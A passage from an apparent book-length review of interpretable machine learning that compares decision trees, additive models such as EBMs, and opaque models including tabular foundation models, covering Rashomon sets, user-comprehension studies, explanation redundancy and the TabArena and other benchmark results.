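Semenova, Rudin and Parr need assumptions to prove that simpler models exist, and the 2023 paper says only that simpler models "may exist" among the good ones. Rudin states the same two conditions, enough noise and good approximation, but concludes that there is no tradeoff when outcomes are noisy. The argument doesn't support such a general claim, but it does give an analyst with noisy data a good reason to look for a simple model, even without knowing how much noise there is.

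### Listing every good tree

In 2022, Rui Xin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, a program that lists the entire Rashomon set of sparse trees, those with few leaves. It builds on GOSDT and uses the same score (error plus leaf penalty), but it can discard a group of trees only if every tree in it is certain to score worse than the best by more than the chosen margin. TreeFARMS therefore keeps many more candidates than GOSDT and needs more time and memory.

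Babbar and colleagues used their lookahead method to approximate these lists for trees up to depth five, with a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and a margin of 0.01. On the HELOC data they found 542 trees, of which 528 were in the true Rashomon set and the other 14 were just outside it. On COMPAS they found 27 trees, all in the true set. Computing the full sets for ten resampled versions of the HELOC data took about an hour and a half, while the approximation took less than six minutes.

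With such a list, a lender could choose a tree that uses only facts an applicant can check, or find out whether any good tree omits a disputed feature. But the trees on the list may differ in accuracy, because the margin applies to the whole score, including the penalty for leaves. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, a tree with two fewer leaves than the best can misclassify up to an additional 5 percent of the training cases and still be on the list.

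The number of good trees is also a poor measure of noise, because data with more features allows more possible trees. Babbar and colleagues found at least 850 good trees on spam email data, where trees are over 90 percent accurate, far more than on the much noisier reoffending data. The theory concerns the share of trees that are good, which a list of the good ones does not show.

An exhaustive search can show whether a small tree matches a more complex model on a particular dataset, which the general argument cannot do. If the best possible ten-leaf tree has a much higher error on new cases than a boosted ensemble, further searching for a tree of that size is unlikely to help. The analyst then needs a larger tree, a different kind of readable model or better features.

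### Images and other outcomes with little noise

Rudin contrasts noisy tables with tasks such as image recognition, where the correct answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, is nearly certain. With so little noise, a more complex model can keep improving long after a simple one has stopped. Rudin thinks this is why researchers who worked on images and language came to expect large gains from complexity, while those who worked on noisy tables kept finding tiny ones.

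Breiman's comparison of single trees with forests fits this pattern, since the gaps in accuracy were much larger for handwritten digits and printed letters than for diabetes. However, a single feature also means less in the digit data than in the diabetes data.

Complex models have a large advantage when the inputs nearly determine the outcome and the rule connecting them is hard to express in a simple model. Low noise alone does not create this advantage. A single tree made almost no errors on Breiman's shuttle data, and two oblique splits on logarithms are enough to classify the balance scale data.

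### Noise that comes from missing features

The amount of label noise in a dataset depends on which features it includes. Bansak asks whether reoffending is fundamentally hard to predict or whether important variables are missing from the data. If variables are missing, the scores on COMPAS might no longer be close once someone collects those variables.

Asking more questions does not necessarily make predictions more accurate. COMPAS uses answers to more than 130 questions, about topics such as income, housing and parents, yet Angelino and colleagues' rule lists matched its accuracy with three features. Lin, Jung and colleagues studied offenders in two other states and added ten risk factors, including education, employment and substance use, to five basic ones. The accuracy of their logistic regression model hardly changed, because few people had a risk above 50 percent and the best prediction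 was almost always that a person would not reoffend. But the model ranked people better by risk, which shows that the extra features removed some of the noise. In one state, the half it ranked as riskiest included 80 percent of those who later returned to prison.

Less noise does not necessarily favour opaque models. In the heart study, adding the diagnosis and the chest scan made the outcome much easier to predict, but the gap between the best and worst of the ten models shrank from 0.0045 to 0.0028. A readable model can use a new column as easily as an opaque model can if the column means something by itself. The result could differ if the missing information were in a scan or a doctor's notes, which a small tree cannot use directly.

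### Small gaps across many decisions

A difference too small to detect in one study can still affect many people. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million offenders. If boosted trees really are 0.7 percentage points more accurate than a readable model, using the readable model for a million people would produce 7,000 more wrong predictions.

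The same calculation is possible for the heart study, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. At the thresholds chosen for screening, the EBM wrongly flagged about 2,400 more people than TabICL did, out of roughly 407,000 without a past heart attack, but it also found about 50 more of the 23,000 who had had one. How much 2,400 extra follow-up tests would matter depends on the test. TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,000 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

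Mistakes in using a model can easily outweigh a gap of this size. Angelino and colleagues point out that in serious criminal cases officials have miscalculated even a fully transparent nine-factor risk score, and a 130-item questionnaire offers many more chances for error. A defendant can check a three-rule list against their own record.

Reading the model can also help explain unequal results. The rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Because the lists use only age, sex and prior offences, Angelino and colleagues could identify a likely reason. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). This does not make the predictions fair, but it gives a court specific factors to debate.

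In the heart study, the EBM with a single threshold identified 89 percent of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75 percent of the women. XGBoost had almost the same gap, about 13 points, which was far larger than any difference in accuracy between the two models. Editing the EBM's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and this can also be done with opaque models.

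## How large a tree people can follow

Giving up accuracy for a readable model makes sense only if people can read it. Most comparisons measure accuracy carefully but measure readability only by counting nodes or leaves.

Depth alone is a poor measure of how much there is to read in a tree. A balanced tree of depth six has 64 leaves, while a tree of the same depth that sends one group straight to a leaf at every question has only seven. Understanding the whole model requires reading every leaf. Checking one prediction takes six questions in the balanced tree and an average of about two in the lopsided tree, if half of the remaining cases reach a leaf each time.

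### Experiments with readers

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared binary trees with decision tables, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table sets out the combinations of conditions in a grid. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Rewriting a tree as a table with one row per leaf doesn't change its predictions, so trees may be harder to use partly because of how they are drawn.

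Piltaver and colleagues studied only decision trees and varied their size. They used 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, fish and insect, using features such as feathers and eggs, so that nobody needed special knowledge. Sixty-nine people answered the first task, and 52 of them finished the survey (26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists). The table gives the results for the four tasks that had right and wrong answers.

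| Task | What respondents had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the predicted class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter for the animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

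Reading off a prediction was easy, and respondents made no more mistakes when the leaf was deeper in the tree. The explain task took longer, partly because it needed more clicks. The discover task was the hardest, although no tree had more than 11 leaves. Experts got 89 percent of its questions right and students got 64 percent. Some of the students' errors probably came from inexperience with trees rather than from the size of the trees, but a judge or a loan officer may have even less experience.

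The researchers also measured what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question. They varied this depth while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per node the same. In the classify task, greater question depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, which require reading more than one path.

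When respondents rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Its correlation with the average difficulty rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 trees, but direct comparisons support them. Over 90 percent of respondents found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten, while they judged two nine-leaf trees, one of depth two and one of depth four, almost equally difficult. The number of leaves is therefore the better guide to how hard a whole model is to understand, although path length is the better guide to how hard a single prediction is to follow.

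Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31 points, and the tree with four leaves to the one with ten by 1.92. They preferred meaningful feature and class names to meaningless ones by 1.54 points. This suggests that readers lose a good deal when a tree tests the outputs of a neural network, which may have no meaningful names.

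### Tests that a prediction does not need

Even a short path can contain a test that doesn't affect the prediction. In the loan tree, applicant F has an income of at least 30,000 and is under 25, so the tree predicts default. But it also predicts default for everyone with a lower income, so F would get the same prediction at any income. A letter that gave F both conditions as the reason would be accurate, but F might wrongly conclude that income had affected the prediction.

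Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, worked out how to find such redundant tests. One of their examples is a small textbook tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a post:

- If the post is long, predict "skips".
- If it is short and starts a new thread, predict "reads".
- If it is a short follow-up, predict "reads" if the author is known and "skips" if not.

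For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree tests length, thread and author before it predicts "reads". The method checks which of these tests the prediction needs:

1. It finds every leaf with a different prediction. Here these are the leaf for long posts and the leaf for short follow-ups by unknown authors.
2. For each of these leaves, it lists the features whose values on that path are incompatible with the current path. The list for long posts contains only length, and the list for unknown authors contains only author.
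3. It tries to drop the features on the current path one at a time. It can drop a feature if every list still contains at least one of those that remain.

The method drops thread because it is on neither list. The tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author, whether or not the post starts a thread. Without length or author, the remaining conditions would also match a leaf that predicts "skips", so both have to stay.

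A faster version searches the tree directly instead of listing all its paths. For one of the two tree-building programs in the experiments, removing the redundant tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. The resulting explanation has no redundant tests left, but it is not always the shortest possible explanation, which is NP-hard to find.

Izza and colleagues built decision trees from 67 public datasets using two programs. In trees from a commercial program designed for interpretability, limited to a depth of six, an average of 32 percent of paths contained redundant tests. In the deeper trees built by an older program, the average was 47 percent. Published examples of optimal sparse trees had redundant tests on 55 to 75 percent of their paths. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions has only eight leaves, yet one of its paths tests five squares when two would be enough.

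Some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten sensors is on. Every correct tree, including the smallest, has a path on which nine sensors are off and the tenth is on. The tenth sensor alone is enough to set off the alarm, so the other nine conditions on the path are redundant.

A tree for many classes can be large and inaccurate even when it has very little redundancy. The commercial program's tree for printed letters had 64 leaves, the most that a depth of six allows, and was right for only 58 percent of new letters. Only about 1 percent of its paths contained a redundant test, probably because neighbouring leaves seldom predict the same class when there are many classes.

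Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations, which is too harsh for small trees. A path with an unnecessary test is still a sufficient reason for the prediction, and a program can remove the test exactly, without approximating the tree with a second model. But their result does undermine the idea that a person needs to read only one path. In a balanced tree of depth six, a reader can confirm the prediction by answering six questions, but may have to check dozens of other leaves to find out which of the six mattered. The explain task in the survey required a similar judgement, and respondents got about 12 percent of those questions wrong, compared with 2 percent when they only had to classify.

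Removing redundant tests can also leave several different explanations. In one of the deeper trees, one path with ten tests had 39 possible explanations, each using between two and four features. A lender who sent a customer one of the 39 would be giving a correct reason, but the choice among them would be arbitrary. Sets of if-then rules have a similar problem. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) points out that the order in which a program removes redundant rules can change which ones are left.

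### Drawing conclusions from an unstable tree

The Colorado judge who saw a split on District N took it as evidence about the district, not just about the tree. Such conclusions are risky because decision trees are unstable. If a few percent of the cases had been missing, the judge might have seen a tree without District N and could not have known that the original tree was about as accurate.

One reason a tree can change when a few training examples are removed is that two features may be nearly tied. Suppose that, for 1,000 loan applicants, the best question about income classifies 700 correctly and the best question about years in the current job classifies 698 correctly, and that the two questions make their mistakes independently. If the program picks whichever question is right more often, it starts with income. If 20 applicants were removed at random, it would start with years in the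 job about one time in five. Every later split would then apply to different groups of people, so the rest of the tree could change too, while its accuracy stayed nearly the same.

A feature's absence from a tree is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. The tree may leave out years in the job only because income served the same purpose slightly better. Breiman makes the same complaint about traditional statistical models. Two analysts can fit different models to the same data, and both models can pass the usual checks yet give different accounts of what drives the outcome. The conclusions, he writes, are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

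An applicant can still check a decision, because the lender applies one fixed tree. But if the lender rebuilds the tree every year, someone turned down for low income one year could be turned down the next for having been in their job too short a time, with no real change in the applicant or in lending.

Analysts can test for instability by rebuilding the tree on random subsets of the data and trusting only the splits that recur. Listing all the trees that perform almost equally well serves the same purpose. Small models are sometimes very stable. For example, the Broward County rule list, which uses only age and prior offences, came out the same in every round of cross-validation.

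### Which sizes count as readable

The survey suggests that people can follow a single prediction in a tree with a depth of up to about seven. It also suggests that they can understand a whole tree with about ten leaves, but even then only for some purposes, since more than a quarter of the answers in the discover task were wrong.

These figures are the largest sizes Piltaver and colleagues tried, and they kept the trees small so that the text would be legible. No tree in the survey was too large for people to read, and the average rating of every tree was better than "difficult to comprehend". The survey therefore doesn't show the limit for a whole tree, which could be 15 leaves or 40. The tree with 16 leaves that matched a small forest on credit data is just outside the tested range and may well be readable. A balanced tree of depth six has almost six times as many leaves as the largest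 tree in the survey. There is good reason to think people can follow one of its predictions, but very little to think they can grasp the whole tree.

The evidence is weak even within the tested range. The respondents came from one research institute in Slovenia and one university department in Croatia, and all worked in or studied computing. The trees were about animals, so some respondents may have answered partly from what they already knew. All but one of the original features were yes/no, whereas a loan tree would have thresholds for income, debt and age, which are probably harder to keep in mind. Piltaver and colleagues want the results confirmed on medical and loan data.

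A lender could get more relevant evidence by testing its own tree with 20 loan officers and 20 customers. It could ask them to classify a few applicants, say what each rejected applicant would have to change to be approved, and name the groups that the tree treats differently from most. If they can classify the applicants but can't do the other two tasks, the tree is small enough for checking decisions but too large for judging the lending policy.

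## Readable models compared on 216 datasets

A lender or hospital that has decided to use a readable model must still choose a type, such as a small tree, a weighted sum or a set of curves. Billa and colleagues compared twelve such methods on 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and 79 with two classes. They believe this is the largest comparison of its kind.

| Method | What a person reads | Outcomes |
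|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, LASSO, generalized linear models | One weight per feature | Numerical |
| Logistic regression | One weight per feature | Two classes |
| Polynomial regression | One weight per feature and per product of features | Numerical |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | One curve per feature, plus at most two pair terms | Both |
| IGANN | One curve per feature, learned by a neural network | Both |
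| Symbolic regression | A formula | Numerical |
| Greedy decision tree | A tree | Both |
| GOSDT | A tree | Two classes |
| k-nearest neighbours | The most similar training cases | Both |
| Naive Bayes | Separate probabilities for each feature | Two classes |

The datasets come from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of 450. Billa and colleagues left out artificial datasets, because many of them come from physics equations and would favour methods that search for equations. They also left out tasks with more than two classes, partly because some of the methods can't handle them. Leaving out these tasks probably makes trees look better than they are, because in Breiman's comparison, single trees lost the most accuracy on digits, letters and types of glass, which have between 6 and 26 classes.

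The comparison used cross-validation with four parts. In each round, every method was trained on two parts, tuned on a third, and tested on the fourth. Tuning could try up to 50 settings within 6,000 seconds, and training the final model could then take up to 300 seconds. The comparison took more than 700,000 training runs in total.

The main results are average ranks. With 216 datasets, a difference of about one place is statistically significant, so the comparison can detect fairly small but consistent advantages. But ranks don't show how large an advantage is. Three methods with accuracies of 90.2, 90.1 and 90.0 percent get the same ranks as three with 95, 80 and 60 percent.

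### Numerical outcomes

EBMs and symbolic regression predicted numerical outcomes best. Trees were in the lowest group, along with the linear methods and k-nearest neighbours. The score was R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

Billa and colleagues also split the datasets into thirds by how closely a linear model fitted them. In the third with the closest fit, trees and k-nearest neighbours did worse than the other methods, which all did about equally well.

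Trees do badly there because axis-aligned splits can only approximate a slope with steps. Suppose the outcome is the sum of d independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no noise. Linear regression gets an R² of 1. Splitting a feature at its midpoint explains three quarters of its variance, so a tree that splits once on each of h features has an R² of 0.75 × h/d. No tree of depth h can do better, because no split explains more than one at the midpoint of a feature's full range.

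The study's settings made the problem worse on datasets with few features. To keep the trees readable, Billa and colleagues limited depth to six or to half the number of features plus one, whichever was smaller. The table shows how this limit affects the sum of equally important features.

| Features | Depth allowed | Best R² at that depth | R² at depth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
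| 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A few features often have most of the influence in real tables, so real trees should lose less than this. But the depth limit probably explains some of the trees' low rank, and trees of depth six would have done better on the smallest tables.

When a linear model fitted poorly, EBMs, IGANN and symbolic regression did better than the other methods. Trees outranked the linear methods when no single feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, and their rank improved on larger datasets.

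Symbolic regression builds formulas from arithmetic, logarithms, exponentials and sines, and looks for one that is both short and accurate. It could find a formula such as weight divided by height squared, which a tree can only approximate with many leaves. It ranked lower on large datasets. Billa and colleagues suspected that the time limit was the cause, so they reran the method on ten of these datasets with three times as long, but the scores hardly changed. The chosen formulas stayed short even when there were many cases, and the researchers conclude that the penalty on length reduced accuracy by ruling out longer formulas that the data would have supported. A user who would accept a longer formula could relax the penalty.

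Polynomial regression has the opposite problem. With ten features, a model that includes all products of up to three of them (counting squares and cubes) has 285 terms. LASSO, which sets small weights to zero, removes some of these, but the final models still had many more terms than ordinary linear regression.

In a harder test, the researchers removed a quarter of the outcomes from the training data, such as the most expensive quarter of houses, and tested the models on those cases. Trees dropped in the ranking. A leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, so a tree can't predict a price higher than any it was trained on. This can't fully explain the drop, because k-nearest neighbours also predicts averages and moved up. The ranks in this test may also mostly compare bad predictions. If prices are spread evenly and the top quarter is missing from training, a tree that predicts the highest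 training price for every expensive house has an R² of −3 on those houses, and no tree can do better.

### Two classes

On datasets with two classes, the differences were smaller. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes was worst. The other five methods had overlapping results, so a small tree did about as well as logistic regression.

The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the model flags). F1 is 2pr/(p + r), where p is precision and r is recall.

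The methods did about equally well on datasets where a case's most similar neighbour often belonged to the other class. This is consistent with noise shrinking the gaps between models, as happens in the calculation for randomly wrong labels. Trees were relatively weak on datasets where similar cases nearly always share a class. They also did worse as the number of features grew, especially GOSDT, probably because a shallow tree can use only a few features for any one case.

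### Predicting which method will win

Billa and colleagues tested whether an analyst could save work by choosing a method based on a few measured properties of a dataset. They built a table with one row per dataset and columns for properties such as the number of cases, the number of features, and how much the classes overlap. For each pair of methods, they trained a random forest to predict the difference in score from these properties.

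For numerical outcomes, a dataset's properties were a useful guide to choosing a model. The most informative properties were the highest correlation between any one feature and the outcome, how well a linear model fits, and whether similar cases have similar outcomes. The researchers recommend trees, symbolic regression or sums of curves over linear models when the relation is far from linear, and LASSO over k-nearest neighbours when there are many features and few cases.

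For two classes, the forest's R² was negative for many pairs of methods, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average difference. It was somewhat better at predicting how hard a dataset would be for all the methods, with an R² of 0.28. Results were similar with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so the choice of F1 doesn't explain the poor predictions.

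Billa and colleagues conclude that which method wins depends on the geometry of the classes in each dataset, which broad properties don't capture. It may also depend a lot on chance. Suppose two equally good methods disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases. The measured difference in their accuracy then has a standard deviation of one percentage point due to chance. If the true differences between methods also vary by about a point from dataset to dataset, half the variance in the measured differences is due to chance, and no set of properties could predict them with an R² above 0.5. The forest also had only 79 datasets to learn from, compared with 137 for numerical outcomes.

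An analyst with a two-class problem should follow the researchers' advice to try several methods, since trees and logistic regression train quickly.

### Greedy trees and GOSDT

The version of GOSDT in this study first trains a small boosted ensemble to guide its search for the best tree. This saves a lot of time, but GOSDT still took about 100 times as long as the greedy program. The greedy trees had slightly higher F1 scores, and GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes.

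Billa and colleagues show the node counts only in a chart and give no averages. The leaf counts in Fidone and colleagues' smaller comparison correspond to about 23 nodes for greedy trees and 21 for GOSDT's, a very small difference.

The settings probably explain much of the larger gap in the 216-dataset study. GOSDT used a penalty of at least 0.01 for each leaf. The greedy program had no such penalty and did no pruning. Its only limits were a maximum depth and a minimum share of cases per leaf, so it could keep splitting groups even when both halves got the same prediction. Merging such leaves would make the greedy trees smaller without changing any prediction, and would make the comparison of the two search methods fairer.

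The slight edge for greedy trees seems to conflict with van der Linden and colleagues' finding that optimal trees are more accurate at the same depth, but that study compared accuracy rather than F1. The two measures can give very different results when one class is rare, and Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT was particularly sensitive to that imbalance.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training cases belong to the rare class, and the data contain two separate groups of ten cases, each with nine rare ones. Giving one of these groups its own leaf prevents eight errors, or 0.8 percent of the cases. The smallest penalty in the study was 1 percent per leaf, so GOSDT would not add the leaf. If there are no better groups, it predicts the common class for every case, which gives 95 percent accuracy but an F1 score of 0 for the rare class. A greedy tree that isolates both groups raises accuracy only slightly,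 to 96.6 percent, but raises the F1 score to 0.51.

So the result isn't good evidence that greedy search finds better trees. Someone who wants to detect a rare disease with GOSDT should lower the leaf penalty or give errors on the rare class more weight.

### Whether "no trade-off" includes trees

All the methods in this study count as readable, so it can't show how much accuracy any of them loses compared with an opaque model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared readable and opaque models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They tested seven additive models, the family that includes EBMs and IGANN, against seven common machine learning methods on 20 data tables, with about 245 runs per model on each table (68,500 in total). They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

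According to Billa and colleagues, an opaque model came first on 14 of the 20 tables in that study, although the best additive models were close behind. The other six tables are enough to refute the strict claim that readable models always do worse, but readable models could still do slightly worse on average. The count is weak evidence that they do, because if each table were a coin toss, one side or the other would win at least 14 of 20 about 12 percent of the time.

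A larger body of work also supports additive models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of papers that tested both on real tables, found no significant average difference on any of three performance measures. But most of those networks were plain, older designs, and comparisons with newer ones are lacking, according to the review.

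None of this applies to single trees. Kruschel and colleagues base their conclusion on additive models, and in the 216-dataset study, trees ranked well below EBMs at predicting numerical outcomes and slightly below them at two-class classification. If EBMs roughly match opaque models, a small tree will usually be somewhat less accurate than either, particularly when the outcome is a number and many features each add a little to it.

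The additive models that do so well can be very large. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had an average AUROC of 0.908 on 24 real datasets, compared with 0.909 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. But the EBMs had 2,278 components on average, while a full tree of depth six has 127 nodes. RuleFit, which adds up weighted if-then rules, used no more than about 140 components. On 16 artificial datasets it scored 0.929, compared with 0.935 for EBMs with 4,765 components.

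Counting components exaggerates how hard an EBM is to read, because thousands of numbers can appear as a few dozen charts. A reader can study the curve for age without looking at any other curve. In a tree, a question about age applies only to the cases that reach it, so its meaning depends on the questions above it. Kruschel and colleagues placed decision trees low on their interpretability scale. Billa and colleagues call that placement counterintuitive, and they compare sizes only within a family, trees with trees and linear models with linear models. The low placement seems less strange for large trees, given how much trouble Piltaver and colleagues' respondents had finding unusual groups in trees with at most 11 leaves. But those respondents saw only trees, so we can't tell from the survey whether 30 curves are easier to understand than 30 leaves.

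## Readable models against the strongest opaque ones

The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models grows whenever someone publishes a better opaque model, even if readable models don't get worse. Several much stronger models for tabular data have appeared since the start of 2025, so a gap measured in 2022 is a poor estimate of today's gap. A public leaderboard that keeps adding new models gives a more current estimate.

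### How TabArena tests models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up such a leaderboard in *TabArena*. Two of them checked 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand, and the team kept only 51. The rest included duplicates, artificial data, tables with fewer than 500 training cases, and images or text turned into tables. At least 16 of the rejected datasets were images of handwritten digits or letters, the kind of data on which single trees did worst in Breiman's comparison. Of the 51 tables kept, 30 have two classes, eight have more than two, and 13 have a numerical outcome.

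The procedure is the same for each table:

1. The researchers divide the table at random into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and rotate the parts. They repeat this ten times for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones.
2. The default version of a model uses its standard settings.
3. The tuned version uses the best of 201 settings, judged by cross-validation within the training data.
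4. The tuned and ensembled version averages the predictions of several settings, with weights that also come from the training data.

The last step gives opaque models their best chance, but it makes the EBM harder to read. For a numerical outcome, an average of several EBMs is still a sum of curves, though possibly with more pair terms. For two classes, the average generally isn't a sum of curves, because each EBM adds up log odds while the program averages probabilities. The tuned EBM without this step scored somewhat lower, and even that version averages eight models from cross-validation.

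### What an Elo score means

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. On each table, the better of two models wins, whether by a little or a lot. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win 50 percent of the comparisons between them. A model with a 160-point lead wins about 72 percent, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91 percent. A random forest with default settings always has a rating of 1,000, which fixes the scale.

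Elo ratings, like average ranks, don't reflect the size of each win. An EBM whose AUROC was 0.001 lower than a boosted ensemble's on every table would lose every comparison and get a far lower rating.

Erickson and colleagues also published the results for each dataset, so the ratings can be translated into errors. The table below shows how far four tuned and ensembled models fell short of the best opaque model, calculated from the published results for 29 datasets with two classes and 12 with numerical outcomes. The last column uses the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

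| Model | Elo | Median AUROC lost, two classes | Median extra error, numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 0.003 | 2.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 0.007 | 13.5% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 0.015 | 7.8% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 0.022 | 70% |

With two classes, the EBM's loss is usually small. The 0.007 figure slightly overstates it, because it compares the EBM with whichever of about a dozen opaque models happened to do best on the test data. Against LightGBM alone, the median loss was 0.002. LightGBM did better on 19 of the 29 tables, the EBM on six, and they tied to three decimal places on four.

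One of the ties was on the HELOC credit data, where both scored 0.799 and the best opaque model scored 0.801. Rudin's claim about credit data had lacked an independent comparison, and this result provides one, at least for sums of curves. But the EBM trailed by at least 0.04 on three tables, on software defects, employees' access requests at Amazon, and coupons offered to drivers. Almost all the columns in the last two contain categories rather than numbers, and the effect of one category may depend on several others, which a sum of curves with a few pair terms can't represent.

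EBMs lost much more accuracy on numerical outcomes, although they were among the best readable models for such outcomes in the 216-dataset comparison. When predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, the EBM had a typical error of 1.94 decibels, compared with 1.07 for the best opaque model. But on health insurance costs, no single opaque model did better than the EBM. Random forests lost less accuracy than EBMs on numerical outcomes and more with two classes, a difference that the Elo ranking of the two models doesn't show.

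TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the tables. It was 14.4 percent for the EBM, 8.3 percent for LightGBM and 30.6 percent for linear models. Unlike Elo, improvability depends on how much a model loses by, but it can make a tiny difference look large when errors are rare. On airline customer satisfaction, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.986 and the best opaque model 0.995. If error is one minus the AUROC, the best model's error was almost two thirds lower. On the coupon data, the AUROC difference was five times as large, but the error was only 23 percent lower.

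### How a tabular foundation model predicts

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, mostly on artificial tables, and then apply to new tables without further training. During training, a program creates a random rule, generates a table from it and hides some of the outcomes. The network predicts the hidden outcomes from the other rows, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. After training on millions of such tables, the network can make good predictions for new tables.

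To use such a model for the loan data, a lender would enter all eight applicants with their outcomes, along with a new applicant whose outcome is unknown. The network then produces a probability of default in one pass, without changing its weights. Kalelioğlu, in *Tabular Models Benchmark*, describes this as a fast form of Bayesian inference. Roughly, the network averages over the many rules that could have produced the eight rows, counting those that fit the rows well more heavily.

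The lender has no tree or set of curves to read, because the network computes the prediction from its fixed weights and the whole table at once.

According to Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, TabPFN, the first of these models, could handle up to 1,000 rows in 2022, its second version 10,000 in 2025, and TabPFN-2.5 50,000. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to a million in May 2026. Although its model was trained only on artificial tables and not tuned, it outperformed every other single model on TabArena, including the tuned and ensembled ones.

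### The leaderboard in 2026

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* has a copy of the leaderboard from 10 June 2026. The table compares this copy with the original ratings, using the best version of each model.

| Model | 2025 paper | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | not yet published | 1673 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | not yet published | 1596 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 1513 |
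| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 1433 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 1417 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 962 |

In the 2025 paper, the EBM was 277 points behind the leader, which means it would lose to it in about 83 percent of comparisons. By June 2026 the gap was 401 points, or a loss in 91 percent of comparisons, although the EBM's own rating had barely changed. Ratings from different dates are only roughly comparable because each new model changes the mix of wins and losses. LightGBM, for example, lost 99 points even though its listed training and prediction times had not changed, which suggests that nobody had rerun it.

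Kalelioğlu's test, updated in October 2026, helps express the new models' lead in terms of AUROC. It covers 19 datasets, 15 of them with two classes, and includes foundation models newer than TabPFN-3. Every model used fixed settings without tuning. The table gives average AUROC by dataset size, separately for datasets with only numerical columns and those that also have categorical columns.

| Datasets | Logistic regression | Best boosted trees | TabPFN-3 | LimiX-2 |
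|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numerical | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Up to 1,000 rows, mixed | 0.775 | 0.918 | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, numerical | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, mixed | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| Over 10,000 rows, numerical | 0.827 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Over 10,000 rows, mixed | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.892 |

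TabPFN-3 was ahead of the best boosted trees by at most 0.013, and LimiX-2, which had the highest rating, was ahead by 0.016 to 0.026. Tuning would probably have narrowed both gaps, but LimiX-2's lead is larger than the amount by which the EBM typically trailed LightGBM in the 2025 results. An EBM that keeps up with boosted trees may therefore still be two or three hundredths behind the newest opaque models. In the heart-disease comparison, however, the best foundation model was only 0.0010 ahead of the EBM.

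The highest score in the table, 0.996, comes from a single dataset of electricity prices. Kalelioğlu divided the rows at random, so a model could often learn from prices recorded shortly before and after the one it had to predict, which is impossible when forecasting tomorrow's price.

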